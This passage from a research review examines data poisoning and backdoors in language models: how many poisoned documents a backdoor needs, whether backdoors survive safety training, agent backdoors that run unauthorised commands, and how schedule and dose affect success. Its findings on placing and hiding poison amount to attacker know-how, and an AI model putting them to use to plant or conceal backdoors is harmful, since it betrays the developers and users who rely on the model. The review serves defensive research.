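Theory partly supports the count rule. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) studied how strong a trigger must be to reach a given attack success rate as the poisoned fraction of a class shrinks. They analysed a classifier small enough to solve exactly, with two classes of normally distributed data. The attacker adds a trigger of strength α to a fraction π of one class and gives those samples the other class's label. The strength α is the size of the shift the trigger causes, so a stronger trigger is more visible in an image.

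The trigger strength needed at a given poisoned fraction π depends on whether the model learns its own features. If its internal representation stays frozen and only the final linear step is trained, the required strength is proportional to π^(−1/2). If the representation adapts to the data, as in modern networks, part of the model becomes a detector for the trigger, and the required strength is proportional to π^(−1/4). Cutting the poisoned fraction by a factor of 100 therefore requires a trigger ten times stronger in the frozen model but only about 3.2 times stronger in the adaptive one. Seddik and Seddik found the same ordering in networks trained on three standard image datasets.

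They fairly describe this as consistent with the findings of Souly and colleagues, but they do not derive a constant count. Suppose the number of poisoned samples stays fixed while the dataset grows by a factor of 22, as it did between the smallest and largest models trained at 20 tokens per parameter. The poisoned fraction falls by the same factor, and the adaptive model needs a trigger about 2.2 times stronger, compared with 4.7 times for the frozen one. If the required count were constant, the trigger would not need to be stronger. The analysis also assumes unlimited data, so its equations do not include a number of samples. It explains why dilution hinders an attacker less than older theory implied, but not why dilution had almost no effect in some experiments.

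The type of harm also affects whether the number of poisoned samples or their share of the training set is the better measure. Halder and colleagues found that damage to a model's predictions on clean text follows an approximate power law in the poisoning rate, which makes sense when all of the clean data counteracts the poison.

### Poison without a trigger

If the number of poisoned samples matters because triggers are rare, then the effect of poison without a trigger should depend on its share of the training data, because ordinary text on the same subject competes with it. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of poison by pretraining five models, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on web text with a small amount of material that favoured one company over a competitor. They then checked whether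 each model assigned a higher probability to new statements that favoured the same company.

They fixed the poisoning rate at 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001% of tokens and trained every model on about 40 tokens per parameter, so at a given rate the largest model trained on about 20 times as much poison as the smallest. Yet the effect before any fine-tuning was roughly the same at every model size, especially at the higher rates. If the number of poisoned samples alone determined the effect, it should have grown with model size. Another possible reason it did not is saturation, since the additional poison repeated the same 40 short texts.

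### Harder behaviours

Producing gibberish and switching languages are simple behaviours to learn. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that success with 250 documents in this setting does not prove that an attacker could use so few to install a complex behaviour, such as a policy for stealing data, in a frontier model. Souly and colleagues left open whether more complex behaviours require more poisoned documents. Two studies from autumn 2026 bear on this question. Both used agents, models that carry out tasks by issuing commands on a computer, and the backdoor made the agent run an unauthorised command when a trigger was present.

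*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times, varying the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and, independently, the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181. A backdoor counted as installed if it worked on at least 90% of triggered requests. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached that level, even when they made up almost half of the dataset, and success became common at about 1,000. Success showed no steady trend with the share of poisoned examples. This supports, in a new setting, the rule that a backdoor's success depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share, although the amount of clean data varied only fourfold.

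The required number of poisoned samples was roughly ten times what GPT-3.5-turbo needed to learn to switch languages. The behaviour may well be harder to learn, but the model, the fine-tuning method and the clean examples also differed. Pallakonda and colleagues paired each poisoned conversation with a clean one that was nearly identical apart from the trigger, which gave the model many close counterexamples.

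Near the threshold, the attack's success depended on the random seed. In one setting, four runs that differed only in their seed had attack success rates ranging from 23% to 99.7%. Their final training losses (the average error that training is meant to reduce) were almost the same, so a developer could not have told from the loss whether the attack had worked.

The balance between poisoned and clean data affected how well the backdoor stayed hidden. When poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of the 36 backdoored models ran the unauthorised command on at most 2% of ordinary requests. When they did, only 7 of 27 stayed within that rate. So the number of poisoned examples determined whether the model learned the behaviour, and the clean examples taught it when not to use it. Poisoning rates in pretraining are so low that an attacker could easily avoid outnumbering the clean examples.

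In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor during pretraining and tested it after several further stages of clean training. Their results give much less support to the idea that a small, constant number of poisoned documents is enough. With 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor had a 0% success rate in all five combinations of model and trigger they tested, using models of 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters. The models might never have learned the behaviour, or the later training might have removed it. Each combination was run only once.

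They also placed 50,000 poisoned documents in training sets matched to each model's size, which allows a rough test of the count rule for this behaviour. All three models had the same trigger. The success rates below are the shares of test prompts on which at least one of 32 attempts produced the command, so they are higher than single-attempt rates would be.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoning rate (share of tokens) | Success after all training stages |
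|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 0.01% | 0.8% |

Neither a constant count nor a constant share would produce this pattern. But each row is a single run, and Hu and colleagues saw very large differences between seeds elsewhere. With a more effective trigger and a poisoning rate of 0.1%, three 1.7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their seed scored between 24.4% and 83.5%. The table is therefore only weak evidence against the count rule.

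Their main experiment is more informative about model size. All three sizes trained on the same 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poison, so the count and the share were both fixed. The final success rate with the more effective trigger averaged 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. Larger models learned more from the same poison, which fits the idea that greater ability can offset dilution. However, the amount of poison was large, at about half a million documents, since a rate of 0.01% was 50,000.

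Souly and colleagues conclude that poisoning gets easier as models grow, because a larger dataset offers more places to plant the same number of documents. Their evidence is good for simple backdoors with rare triggers, up to 13 billion parameters and 260 billion tokens. The later pretraining studies do not extend that range, as the largest models had 4 billion parameters in Hu and colleagues' study and 1.3 billion in Graf and colleagues'. The number of poisoned documents needed appears constant over a twentyfold range of data, but it could still rise if datasets grew another thousandfold.

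### Survival through safety training

Before releasing a pretrained language model, developers usually train it to imitate example answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning, and then train it on people's preferences between answers or with rewards for good results. A backdoor from pretraining is only useful to an attacker if it survives this later training.

Souly and colleagues tried to remove their language-switching backdoor with a method they called simulated alignment. Since German output stood in for harmful behaviour, they fine-tuned the poisoned models on German questions with English answers. For the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, 2,000 such samples reduced attack success almost to zero, with or without ordinary instruction training beforehand. For GPT-3.5-turbo, which had acquired the backdoor in fine-tuning, 100 samples reduced attack success to below 30%.

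That is encouraging for developers, but the fix was designed for this particular backdoor. A developer who didn't know about the backdoor would have no reason to collect German questions with English answers. Ordinary safety training does cover some behaviours that attackers want, above all compliance with harmful requests. Safety datasets contain many refusals but nothing about gibberish, which may explain why Zhang and colleagues found that gibberish backdoors survived fine-tuning and preference training while backdoors for harmful compliance mostly did not.

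*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) found that backdoors could survive standard safety training and that larger models were more likely to keep them. Souly and colleagues point out that those backdoors came from deliberate fine-tuning, not from a few documents in a pretraining set.

Hu and colleagues have since shown that a backdoor planted during pretraining can survive later clean training, though at a much higher dose of poison. The clean training consisted of supervised fine-tuning, preference training on safety data and reinforcement learning, in which the model practised command-line tasks and received rewards for correct results. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the average success rate after the three stages was 92.0%, 91.3% and 92.7% with the more effective trigger, and 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5% with the other. The last two stages evidently did little to remove the backdoor. The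 effect of supervised fine-tuning is harder to judge, because the backdoor hardly showed before the model had learned to respond as an agent. Fine-tuning may have removed part of the backdoor while making the rest visible.

*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) reports that, in the software-engineering agents it covers, clean supervised fine-tuning cut attack success substantially. The reinforcement learning that followed could preserve the remaining attack success, and in some settings increased it.

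Evidence conflicts on whether larger models retain more of a poison's effect after clean training. In the experiments of Hu and colleagues, attack success after all the clean training rose with model size for every attack that worked at all. Graf and colleagues found the opposite for their poison without a trigger. After the same supervised fine-tuning, the 65-million-parameter model kept about 40% of the original effect and the 709-million-parameter model kept less than 15%. The presence of a trigger could account for the difference. Clean fine-tuning data almost never contains a rare trigger, so it does little to change the model's response to one, while a general bias affects ordinary answers that fine-tuning can change. Nobody has yet tested this by comparing both kinds of poison under the same training at the same model sizes.

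## How ordinary performance falls as the poisoning rate rises

In an availability attack, all of the clean data counteracts the poison, so the natural measure of the dose is the share of poison. Theorists usually describe this with a mixture model. If *P* is the distribution of clean samples and *Q* the distribution of poisoned ones, the training data comes from

(1 − η)P + ηQ.

Each sample comes from *Q* with probability η, independently of the others, so η is the poisoning rate as a share of all samples. A run of a million samples at a rate of 0.1% will usually contain between about 940 and 1,060 poisoned samples. The instantaneous rate is constant on average, so the mixture model describes a uniform schedule and leaves out timing. The damage a given η can do depends heavily on how freely the attacker can choose *Q*.

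### The limit for malicious noise

The classical result gives the attacker almost complete freedom. It belongs to the theory of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. A PAC learner must, with high probability, find a rule whose error on new inputs is below a chosen level ε. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, let an attacker replace each training sample with probability η. The attacker knows the correct rule and the learner's internal state, and has unlimited computing power. They proved that no learner can guarantee an error below ε once the noise rate reaches

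η = ε / (1 + ε).

More data or a better algorithm doesn't help.

The proof takes two candidate rules that agree on most inputs and disagree on a fraction ε of them. Suppose ε is 10%, which puts the limit on the poisoning rate at 0.1/1.1, or 9.09%. At that rate, 1,000 of every 1,100 training samples are clean and 100 are poisoned. About 100 of the clean samples fall in the disputed group, with correct labels. The attacker uses all 100 poisoned samples to show the same inputs with the opposite label, so each label appears about 100 times. If the other rule were correct, the attacker could have produced the same data. The learner can only guess, and a wrong guess means an error of 10%. Above the limit, the attacker can leave some of its samples unaltered and still produce the same tie.

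Kearns and Li interpret the theorem to mean that 90% accuracy requires less than about 10% error in the data. Their proof uses separate streams of positive and negative examples, with a disputed input in each. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) has a version closer to the one above, in which a single disputed input arrives with both labels equally often. The fraction ε/(1 + ε) is also the poisoned share of a dataset when an attacker adds ε poisoned samples for every clean one. The theorem therefore means that the ratio of poisoned to clean samples must stay below the error rate the developer is willing to accept.

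Rearranging the formula gives η/(1 − η) as the lowest error that a learner can guarantee at a poisoning rate of η. According to *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (2026), a learner can roughly achieve this by choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest training samples. The correct rule disagrees only with poisoned samples, which are a share η of the data. A rule with an error of *e* on clean inputs disagrees with at least (1 − η)*e* of the data, so it can be chosen only if (1 − η)*e* is at most η. The guaranteed error is 1.01% at a poisoning rate of 1% and 25% at a rate of 20%. At low rates, the worst-case error is nearly proportional to the poisoning rate.

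A learner that may answer at random can halve this limit. In the example, it could flip a coin on every input in the disputed group, for an expected error of 5% whichever rule is correct. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* gives an algorithm whose error comes as close as desired to half of η/(1 − η), the best any learner can do. Kearns and Li remark that their results also cover randomised rules, but the coin flip shows that this limit holds only for fixed rules.

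*Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* shows that a learner which minimises disagreements with its training data can need a number of samples proportional to 1/Δ², where Δ is the gap between the actual noise rate and the limit, ε/(1 + ε). Halving the gap can therefore quadruple the data needed. The limit also does not account for computing time. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) describes a general way to make an efficient learner tolerate malicious noise, but only at a rate of roughly log(*s*)/*s*, where *s* is the number of samples the learner needs without noise. For a learner that needs 1,000 samples, that rate is about 0.7%, up to a constant factor.

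### How far the worst case applies

The limit is so low because the attacker concentrates the poison. If labels flip at random instead, some learners can tolerate any rate below 50%, given enough data. In the example above, random flips at a rate of 9% would leave about 91 of every 100 disputed samples correctly labeled, so a majority vote would identify the correct label.

Kearns and Li found much stricter limits for learners that train only on positive examples. If the correct rule is a list of conditions that must all hold, drawn from *n* yes-or-no attributes, such a learner can tolerate a malicious noise rate of less than ε/(*n* − 1), where ε is the target error. With 21 attributes and a target error of 10%, the rate must be below 0.5%.

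Mahloujifar (2018) points out that the proof relies on specially chosen, even pathological, distributions of data. The disputed group in the proof has exactly the size that suits the attacker's budget, and an actual dataset may contain no such group. The damage grows nearly in proportion to the budget only if the group's size changes with it. For a fixed dataset with one disputed group of 10%, a majority vote makes no mistakes up to a poisoning rate of 9.09% and then gets the whole group wrong.

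For a simple enough model, researchers can calculate a limit on the damage that poisoning can do. Sato, Aumüller and Matsui (2026), in *Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions*, study databases that use a straight line to predict where a record sits in a sorted list. An inserted record pushes every later one back by one place, which makes the line fit worse. For a given list and number of insertions, they compute an upper bound on the squared error that any attack can cause. Over 3,000 cases, the bound was on average 1.03 times the error that an existing attack achieved, and never more than 1.25 times, so the existing attack was nearly as harmful as possible. Nobody has a comparable calculation for a language model.

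### A power law in language models

Halder and colleagues measured the damage directly. They pre-trained language models of about 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text, at poisoning rates higher than those in most backdoor studies. Their poison consisted of short chat exchanges in which the user's message contained a fixed trigger. The reply was random text in some runs and French in others. Each poisoned model had a clean counterpart with the same architecture, number of training tokens and optimisation schedule, and they tested both on the same held-out clean text. Their measure of damage is the relative rise in perplexity,

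Δ = (perplexity of the poisoned model / perplexity of the clean model) − 1.

If the clean model scores 20 and the poisoned one 21, Δ is 0.05. The models are carefully but imperfectly matched. With equal token budgets, the poisoned model trains on slightly less clean text, so a small part of Δ comes from that missing text.

The results approximately followed a power law,

Δ ≈ Cη^a,

in which the exponent *a* was not a whole number. Both *C* and *a* changed during training, and at the end of the planned token budget both were higher for larger models. A higher *C* means more damage at every rate, while a higher *a* means less, especially at low rates. Neither number alone shows whether larger models are more fragile.

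The exponent *a* determines how much a developer gains by removing poison. Cutting the poisoning rate tenfold divides the damage by 10^*a*, which is 100 if *a* is 2 but only about 3 if *a* is 0.5. A filter that caught 90% of the poison and removed hardly any clean data would therefore prevent 99% of the damage in the first case and 68% in the second.

### Why a smooth objective gives an exponent of 2

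A simple argument suggests that *a* should be exactly 2. Suppose a model has one parameter θ, the clean loss is θ²/2 and the poison loss is (θ − 10)²/2. Clean data alone would put θ at 0, and poison alone would put it at 10. Training on the mixture minimises

(1 − η)θ²/2 + η(θ − 10)²/2,

and the minimum is at θ = 10η. The parameter has moved in proportion to the poisoning rate. But the clean loss is flat at its minimum, so a small move costs very little, and the damage is (10η)²/2 = 50η². It is 0.5 at a rate of 10% and 0.005 at a rate of 1%.

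Halder and colleagues proved that the same thing happens with any number of parameters. Let *H* be the matrix of second derivatives of the clean training loss at its optimum θ₀, and let *g* be the gradient of the poison loss at that point. For a small η, the new optimum is at

θ₀ − ηH⁻¹g,

plus terms of order η². If *G* is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on clean test data, the damage is

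(η²/2) gᵀH⁻¹GH⁻¹g,

plus terms of order η³. The proof assumes that both training losses are analytic, meaning that a power series describes them near θ₀, and that the clean loss curves upwards in every direction. It also assumes that the clean test loss has its minimum at θ₀. If that last assumption fails, for example because training stopped early, a term proportional to η appears. But a power series contains only whole-number powers, so a true exponent of 1.3 or 0.6 would mean that the damage isn't analytic in η at all.

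The malicious-noise limit escapes the theorem because it counts errors, and an error count jumps when the model changes its answer.

### How heavy tails produce a fractional exponent

Halder and colleagues then built a model that does give fractional exponents. It is a form of linear regression with many coefficients, in which each sample carries information about one coefficient, chosen at random. Clean samples vary greatly in weight. The share with a weight above *t* is *t*^(−*q*), so a smaller *q* means a heavier tail, with more of the information in rare samples with very large weights. At *q* = 3, one sample in a thousand has a weight above 10.

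Truncation protects a learner by capping the influence of any one sample at some level τ. The poisoned samples misstate their coefficient by an amount proportional to τ, so they do about as much harm as the cap allows. A high cap therefore gives the poison more influence, but a low one distorts the large clean samples. The best cap depends on the poisoning rate and rises without limit as the rate approaches zero, where performance stops varying smoothly with the rate.

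The resulting exponent depends on φ, the number of coefficients divided by the number of samples. If φ stays fixed while the poisoning rate becomes very small, the damage is approximately

Kτ^(−q) + K′ητ²,

where *K* and *K′* don't depend on τ or η. The best cap is proportional to η^(−1/(*q*+2)), and the damage is then proportional to

η^(q/(q+2)).

If there is instead an unlimited amount of data for each coefficient before the rate becomes small, the damage is approximately

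(Aτ^(1−q) + Bητ)²,

again with constants *A* and *B*. The best cap is then proportional to η^(−1/*q*), and the damage to

η^(2−2/q).

At *q* = 3 the exponents are 0.6 and about 1.33. The table compares them with the other cases.

| Setting | Exponent | Fall in damage when the rate falls tenfold | Fall in damage when the rate falls a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth objective at a clean optimum | 2 | 100 times | 10,000 times |
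| Heavy tails, ample data, *q* = 3 | 1.33 | 22 times | 464 times |
| Malicious-noise limit at low rates | 1 | 10 times | 100 times |
| Heavy tails, fixed φ, *q* = 3 | 0.6 | 4 times | 16 times |
| Heavy tails, fixed φ, *q* = 2 | 0.5 | 3.2 times | 10 times |

The order of the limits matters because the poison can be spread across all the coefficients or concentrated in a few. At a poisoning rate of 0.1% and φ = 0.0001, each coefficient gets about 10,000 samples, about ten of them poisoned. The clean samples dilute the poison, so every estimate shifts by an amount proportional to ητ, and the damage is the square of that shift. At the same poisoning rate and φ = 0.5, each coefficient gets only two samples on average. About 99.8% of the coefficients receive no poison, but the other 0.2% receive a poisoned sample and almost no clean ones to dilute it. Each of these has an error of order τ², so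 the average damage is proportional to the number of poisoned coefficients.

Any real dataset is finite, so a sufficiently low poisoning rate always leads to the clumped case. This makes it risky to extrapolate from higher rates. Suppose someone measures an exponent of 1.33 at rates of 1% and above and uses it to predict that the damage falls 464-fold between 1% and 0.01%. If the exponent changes to 0.6 just below 1%, the damage falls only 16-fold, so the predicted damage is too low by a factor of about 29. For very heavy tails, with *q* below about 1.24, the clumped case instead has the higher exponent.

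The formulas measure damage relative to a clean model with no cap, so they include the damage done by the cap itself. With φ fixed and *q* = 3, the cap causes 40% of the total damage at the best setting. A developer who used the cap would still incur this damage if the data turned out to contain no poison.

### From regression to language models

The exponent of 2 and both fractional exponents have been proved, but the fractional ones only for this stylised regression. Halder and colleagues also simulated the regression with finite numbers of samples and coefficients, and the exponents matched the predictions for values of *q* from 1.5 to 4. At *q* = 2, the fitted exponent moved from 1.0 to 0.5 as φ rose, as predicted. The simulations check the mathematics, but they can't show that language models work the same way.

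The link to language models is a hypothesis, and the paper presents it as one. Nobody deliberately capped the influence of samples in those training runs, so the argument needs something else to act as a cap, and it proposes training time. An optimiser quickly learns the directions in which the loss curves steeply and takes much longer over the flat ones. Stopping after a time *T* leaves the flattest directions mostly unlearned, rather as a cap at τ cuts off the largest samples. Longer training picks up more of the remaining clean signal but also gives the poison more influence, because a small push moves a parameter a long way in a flat direction. If the unlearned clean signal shrinks as *T*^(−β) and the influence of the poison grows as *T*^γ, the balance between them gives

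a = 2β / (β + γ).

This requires a heavy tail of very flat directions. Halder and colleagues found numerical signs of such a tail in a 168-million-parameter model trained on 3 billion tokens. The result is encouraging, but it comes from only one model.

A bigger difficulty is that the theory predicts a fractional exponent only if training time increases as the poisoning rate falls, whereas the experiments used the same amount of training at every rate. With training time *T* fixed, the theory predicts the sum of a term proportional to η and a term proportional to η². Over a limited range of rates, this sum can look very much like a power law with an exponent between 1 and 2. Halder and colleagues assume that their training runs were about as long as the theory requires. Runs at much lower rates, with training time increased as the theory requires, would test that assumption.

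### Gradual damage and sudden backdoors

Under any of these power laws, removing some of the poison always reduces the general damage. It may not weaken a backdoor, because a backdoor's success depends mainly on the number of poisoned samples and often jumps from almost nothing to almost complete over a narrow range of that number. If 250 poisoned documents are enough for a backdoor, a developer who removes half of a batch of 1,000 may not weaken it at all. The same removal would cut general damage by 29% at an exponent of 0.5 and by 75% at an exponent of 2.

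Part of the contrast probably comes from the measurements. Perplexity is an average over all the text in a test, so it changes with even a slight shift in the model's predictions. Attack success counts each output as a hit or a miss. If a model always picks its most likely next word, the probability of the attacker's word can rise from 1% to 45% without changing any output, and a little more poison can then make it the most likely word. The contrast also arises because clean data does little to counteract a rare trigger.

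The same poisoned data can both degrade a model's ordinary performance and plant a backdoor. In Halder and colleagues' experiments, every poisoned exchange contained a trigger, so the models may also have acquired backdoors, which can't be detected by measuring perplexity on clean text.

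## Poison early, late or spread through a training run

A model changes with every batch, so the same poisoned sample can have a large effect at one point in training and almost none at another. Suppose a batch contains *B* samples, *m* of them poisoned. In the simplest form of training, those *m* samples change the model's parameters θ by

−λ(m/B)g(θ),

where λ is the current learning rate and *g*(θ) is the average gradient of the loss on the poisoned samples, which points in the direction that raises the loss fastest. The learning rate usually rises during a short warm-up and then falls for the rest of the run, so the same sample carries a different weight at different times. The gradient depends on what the model already knows. A model that can't yet predict ordinary text may have no internal feature that responds to the trigger, which leaves the poison little to build on.

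The effect of poisoned samples also depends on how many share a batch. Those in the same batch all act on the same parameters θ, while those in successive batches act on parameters that earlier poisoned samples have already changed. After the last poisoned batch, clean training keeps changing the parameters and may undo some of the effect. Moving the poison from the start of a run to the end therefore changes several things at once, including how much clean training follows it.

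### Crowded batches

Souly and colleagues tested how crowding poisoned samples into batches affects their language-switching backdoor. They resumed training a half-trained Pythia model for 100 steps on each of nine data mixtures, which combined three proportions of poison with three frequencies of poisoned batches. In a poisoned batch, 10%, 25% or 50% of the 1,024 samples were poisoned (about 102, 256 or 512 samples). Poisoned batches came at every step, every second step or every fifth step.

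At a given density of poisoned samples within a batch, the attack needed about the same number of poisoned samples whether the poisoned batches were consecutive or had four clean batches between them. When the poisoned batches were denser, the attack needed more poisoned samples to reach the same success rate.

The group hypothesizes that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data, and putting more poisoned samples in each batch means fewer updates for the same number of poisoned samples. If only the number of updates mattered, a density of 50% would require five times as many poisoned samples as a density of 10%. The true factor must have been smaller, because the extra poisoned samples in denser batches slightly reduced the number of steps needed.

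The optimiser may be one reason. Most language-model developers use optimisers from the Adam family, which divide each update by a running estimate of the gradient's usual size. A batch with five times as much poison therefore moves the model less than five times as far.

Souly and colleagues don't expect this to matter in realistic attacks, where poisoned samples are sparse. If 250 documents fall at random into a run of 10,000 batches, only about three pairs will share a batch. It matters more when comparing experiments with dense poison.

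### How far along the model is

Souly and colleagues tested whether a model becomes easier or harder to poison as training progresses. They took Pythia checkpoints from steps 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of a 143,000-step run and trained each on up to ten batches of only poisoned samples, at the same low learning rate. All three reached a high attack success rate after four batches. When they used each checkpoint's original learning rate instead, the number of batches needed was still roughly the same, though the results were noisier at step 35,000, where the learning rate was higher.

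This is good evidence that the stage of training matters little over the last three quarters of a run. Because each batch added 1,024 poisoned samples, the test was rather coarse and could have missed a difference of several hundred. The earliest checkpoint had already trained on about 73 billion tokens, so the test didn't measure how a model responds to poison in its first few billion.

Research on memorization suggests that an attacker does better to insert poison late in training. *Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training dynamics, cites findings that later checkpoints memorize new sequences more readily and that models progressively forget earlier data unless it is repeated. The canary experiments in *Unmasking the Secret Code* measured "exposure", which is how probable a planted string is under the model compared with similar random strings. With the learning rate held constant,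 median exposure was 3.68 for early placement, 8.74 for middle and 13.29 for late.

However, a late canary has the advantage that the model has already had more training when the canary appears, and that less training follows to erase it. These were fine-tuning runs on models that were already capable, so forgetting probably explains more of the difference than how far training had progressed.

Wei and colleagues observed the forgetting directly in runs that confined insertions to part of training. For texts inserted 256 times each, memorization rose until the last copy was inserted, then declined. Models trained on the insertions only early in the run finished with lower memorization scores than models trained on them late.

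### Start, end or shuffled

Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on datasets of 1,000 and 10,000 samples, with the backdoor samples at the start, at the end or at random positions, and kept the learning rate constant. The harmful requests that the model was supposed to refuse were always placed with the poisoned samples, so the rest of each dataset contained only harmless instructions.

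Poison shuffled throughout the training data worked best. Poison at the end worked about as well if there were at least 100 poisoned samples. Poison at the start was mostly ineffective by the time fine-tuning finished.

Shuffling may work better partly because it spreads the poison across more batches. The group used batches of 32, so 20 poisoned samples and their 20 matching refusals fill little more than one batch when placed together. The same 20 poisoned samples usually fall into about 15 batches when shuffled through a dataset of 1,000, so about 15 of the model's updates include poison instead of one or two.

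With only 20 poisoned samples, the order was reversed: poison at the start left some trace of the backdoor, while poison at the end failed to install it. Since the amount of poison was the same, the harmless fine-tuning must have made the model harder to poison without completely erasing an existing backdoor. Consistent with this, poison at the end succeeded with fewer poisoned samples after about 1,000 harmless samples than after about 10,000.

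Souly and colleagues say they have no good explanation, but suggest that harmless fine-tuning moves the model's parameters to a region from which the behaviour is harder to learn. Optimisers of the Adam family can also make unusually large updates in their first few steps, which would favour poison at the start. The result conflicts with the idea that later poison is always stronger. It also differs from the Pythia result, in which the amount of earlier clean training made no visible difference, though the Pythia doses were hundreds of times larger.

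### The learning rate when the poison arrives

Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama on datasets of 10,000 samples at several constant learning rates. Lower learning rates required more poisoned samples, as they had with GPT-3.5-turbo, but the backdoor could reach a high success rate across a range of learning rates.

When the group replaced the constant learning rate with one that fell linearly, shuffled poison worked about as well as before, but poison at the end became ineffective because the learning rate was so low by then. Suppose the rate falls to zero, and the last 200 samples of a 10,000-sample dataset consist of 100 poisoned samples and 100 refusals. Those samples make up the last 2% of the run, where the learning rate averages 1% of its starting value. In a 1,000-sample dataset, they make up the last 20%, and the average is 10%. For shuffled poison, the learning rate averages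 50% of its starting value in both cases.

High learning rates also speed up forgetting. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, measured both effects with ordinary documents instead of poison. They re-ran the last stage of pretraining for OLMo 2 1B, an open language model. In this stage, the learning rate falls linearly to zero over 23,852 updates. They replaced a small part of the data with chosen documents, kept the rest the same, and compared the result with the official run.

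Documents inserted in the first 4,000 updates kept at most 21% of their peak effect by the end of the stage, while those inserted late kept a larger share. Yet a document's effect on the finished model depended only weakly on when it was inserted. The early documents must therefore have had a much larger effect at first. This is expected, because the learning rate averaged about 92% of its starting value in the first 4,000 updates and about 8% in the last 4,000.

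Banaei and colleagues then put both models through the official post-training, and 89% of the average effect remained. The number of later updates evidently doesn't determine by itself how much of the effect is lost. These results don't prove that a backdoor would behave the same way, since most of the documents appeared only once and the effect was a slight rise in their likelihood.

### Slow and uneven loss under clean training

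Souly and colleagues trained on three of the Pythia mixtures until attack success was close to 100%, then on clean data alone for at least 1,700 more steps. Attack success fell slowly, at a different rate for each mixture. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. With only three cases, the group does not say which features of the mixture make a backdoor last.

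The differences may have existed before the clean training began. Two backdoors can both reach the maximum attack success of 100% even if one model gives the attacker's output a much higher probability. That model can lose more of this probability before its attack success falls.

In another test, the group trained the 142,000-step checkpoint on five fully poisoned batches, then continued on clean data to the end of the planned run, about 1,000 steps later. Attack success fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so the decline slowed over time. On such a curve, attack success falls about as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000. The learning rate was at its lowest throughout, which probably slowed the decline further.

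After poisoning, triggers similar to the real one also sometimes set off the backdoor. Clean training quickly corrected this, and near-trigger accuracy returned almost to 1 while attack success was still declining. Backdoors planted early in a run may therefore be weaker than fresh ones but more precise, which would make them harder to find by testing inputs that resemble the trigger.

The 1,700 steps are only about 1.2% of the full Pythia run, too few to show whether a backdoor from the first half of pretraining would last to the end. When the poison came at the start of fine-tuning, training on 100,000 harmless samples afterward reduced the attack's success rate on Llama almost to zero, however many poisoned samples the model had seen. At the stated batch size, that is about 3,100 updates, though a figure caption gives 32,000 steps, which looks like a mistake. The harmless samples contained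 neither the trigger nor any harmful requests, so a model can lose a backdoor even when nothing in the clean data contradicts it.

At the much higher doses that Hu and colleagues used, by contrast, the strongest backdoors survived later clean training.

### Dose-response on a rising schedule

The two biological-sequence studies tested backdoors at many checkpoints as the poisoning rate rose. In the DNA study, Koilakos and colleagues detected no activation below a cumulative poisoning rate of about 0.35%. The five backdoors that worked were close to saturation by 1%. In the smaller model, the easiest backdoor's activation rate rose from 2% at a cumulative poisoning rate of 0.35% to 14% at 0.42%, above 80% by about 0.6% and 100% at 0.69%.

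As the poisoning rate on this model's ramp roughly doubled, from 0.35% to 0.69%, the number of poisoned samples rose almost fourfold and the training time doubled. The steep response may therefore not be due to the higher rate alone.

The 0.35% threshold also isn't a safe limit for other models. In the later protein study, Koilakos and colleagues found that one backdoor affected just over half of the outputs at a cumulative rate of 0.013%, which is 27 times lower. The two studies used different models and data, so it's unclear which difference lowered the threshold.

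### Does a ramp need less poison?

In the protein study, at a uniform rate of 1%, most outputs showed the attacker's behaviour only after about 5,000 to 12,500 poisoned blocks. On a ramp that ended at a cumulative rate of 0.1%, the earliest backdoor reached that point after 200 poisoned blocks.

The figure of 200 blocks is the best result from 12 ramped runs, and it is a little uncertain. Koilakos and colleagues sampled 150 outputs at each checkpoint, and the success rate in that run was 51% after 200 blocks, 43% after 300 and 68% after 400. The medians give a fairer comparison. For the design based on ProGen2, an existing protein model, the median was 400 blocks on the ramp and 5,001 under the uniform schedule. For the design based on ProtGPT2, it was 700 and 10,002. By this measure, the ramp needed roughly 12 to 14 times less poison, rather than 25 times less. Even this may be slightly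 too high, because under the uniform schedule the ProGen2 runs crossed 50% somewhere between the checkpoints at 3,004 and 5,001 blocks.

The table shows the first checkpoint at which more than half of the outputs were affected, with each row giving the range over six runs. The last column is calculated from the batch size of 768 blocks. Early in the ramp, no batch contains more than one poisoned block, while every batch under the uniform schedule contains seven or eight.

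| Design and schedule | Poisoned blocks | Training completed | Batches containing poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProGen2, ramp | 200 to 700 | 13% to 24% | 200 to 700 |
| ProGen2, uniform | 5,001 | 4.3% | 651 |
| ProtGPT2, ramp | 700 to 1,000 | 24% to 29% | 700 to 1,000 |
| ProtGPT2, uniform | 7,505 to 12,498 | 6.4% to 10.6% | 977 to 1,627 |

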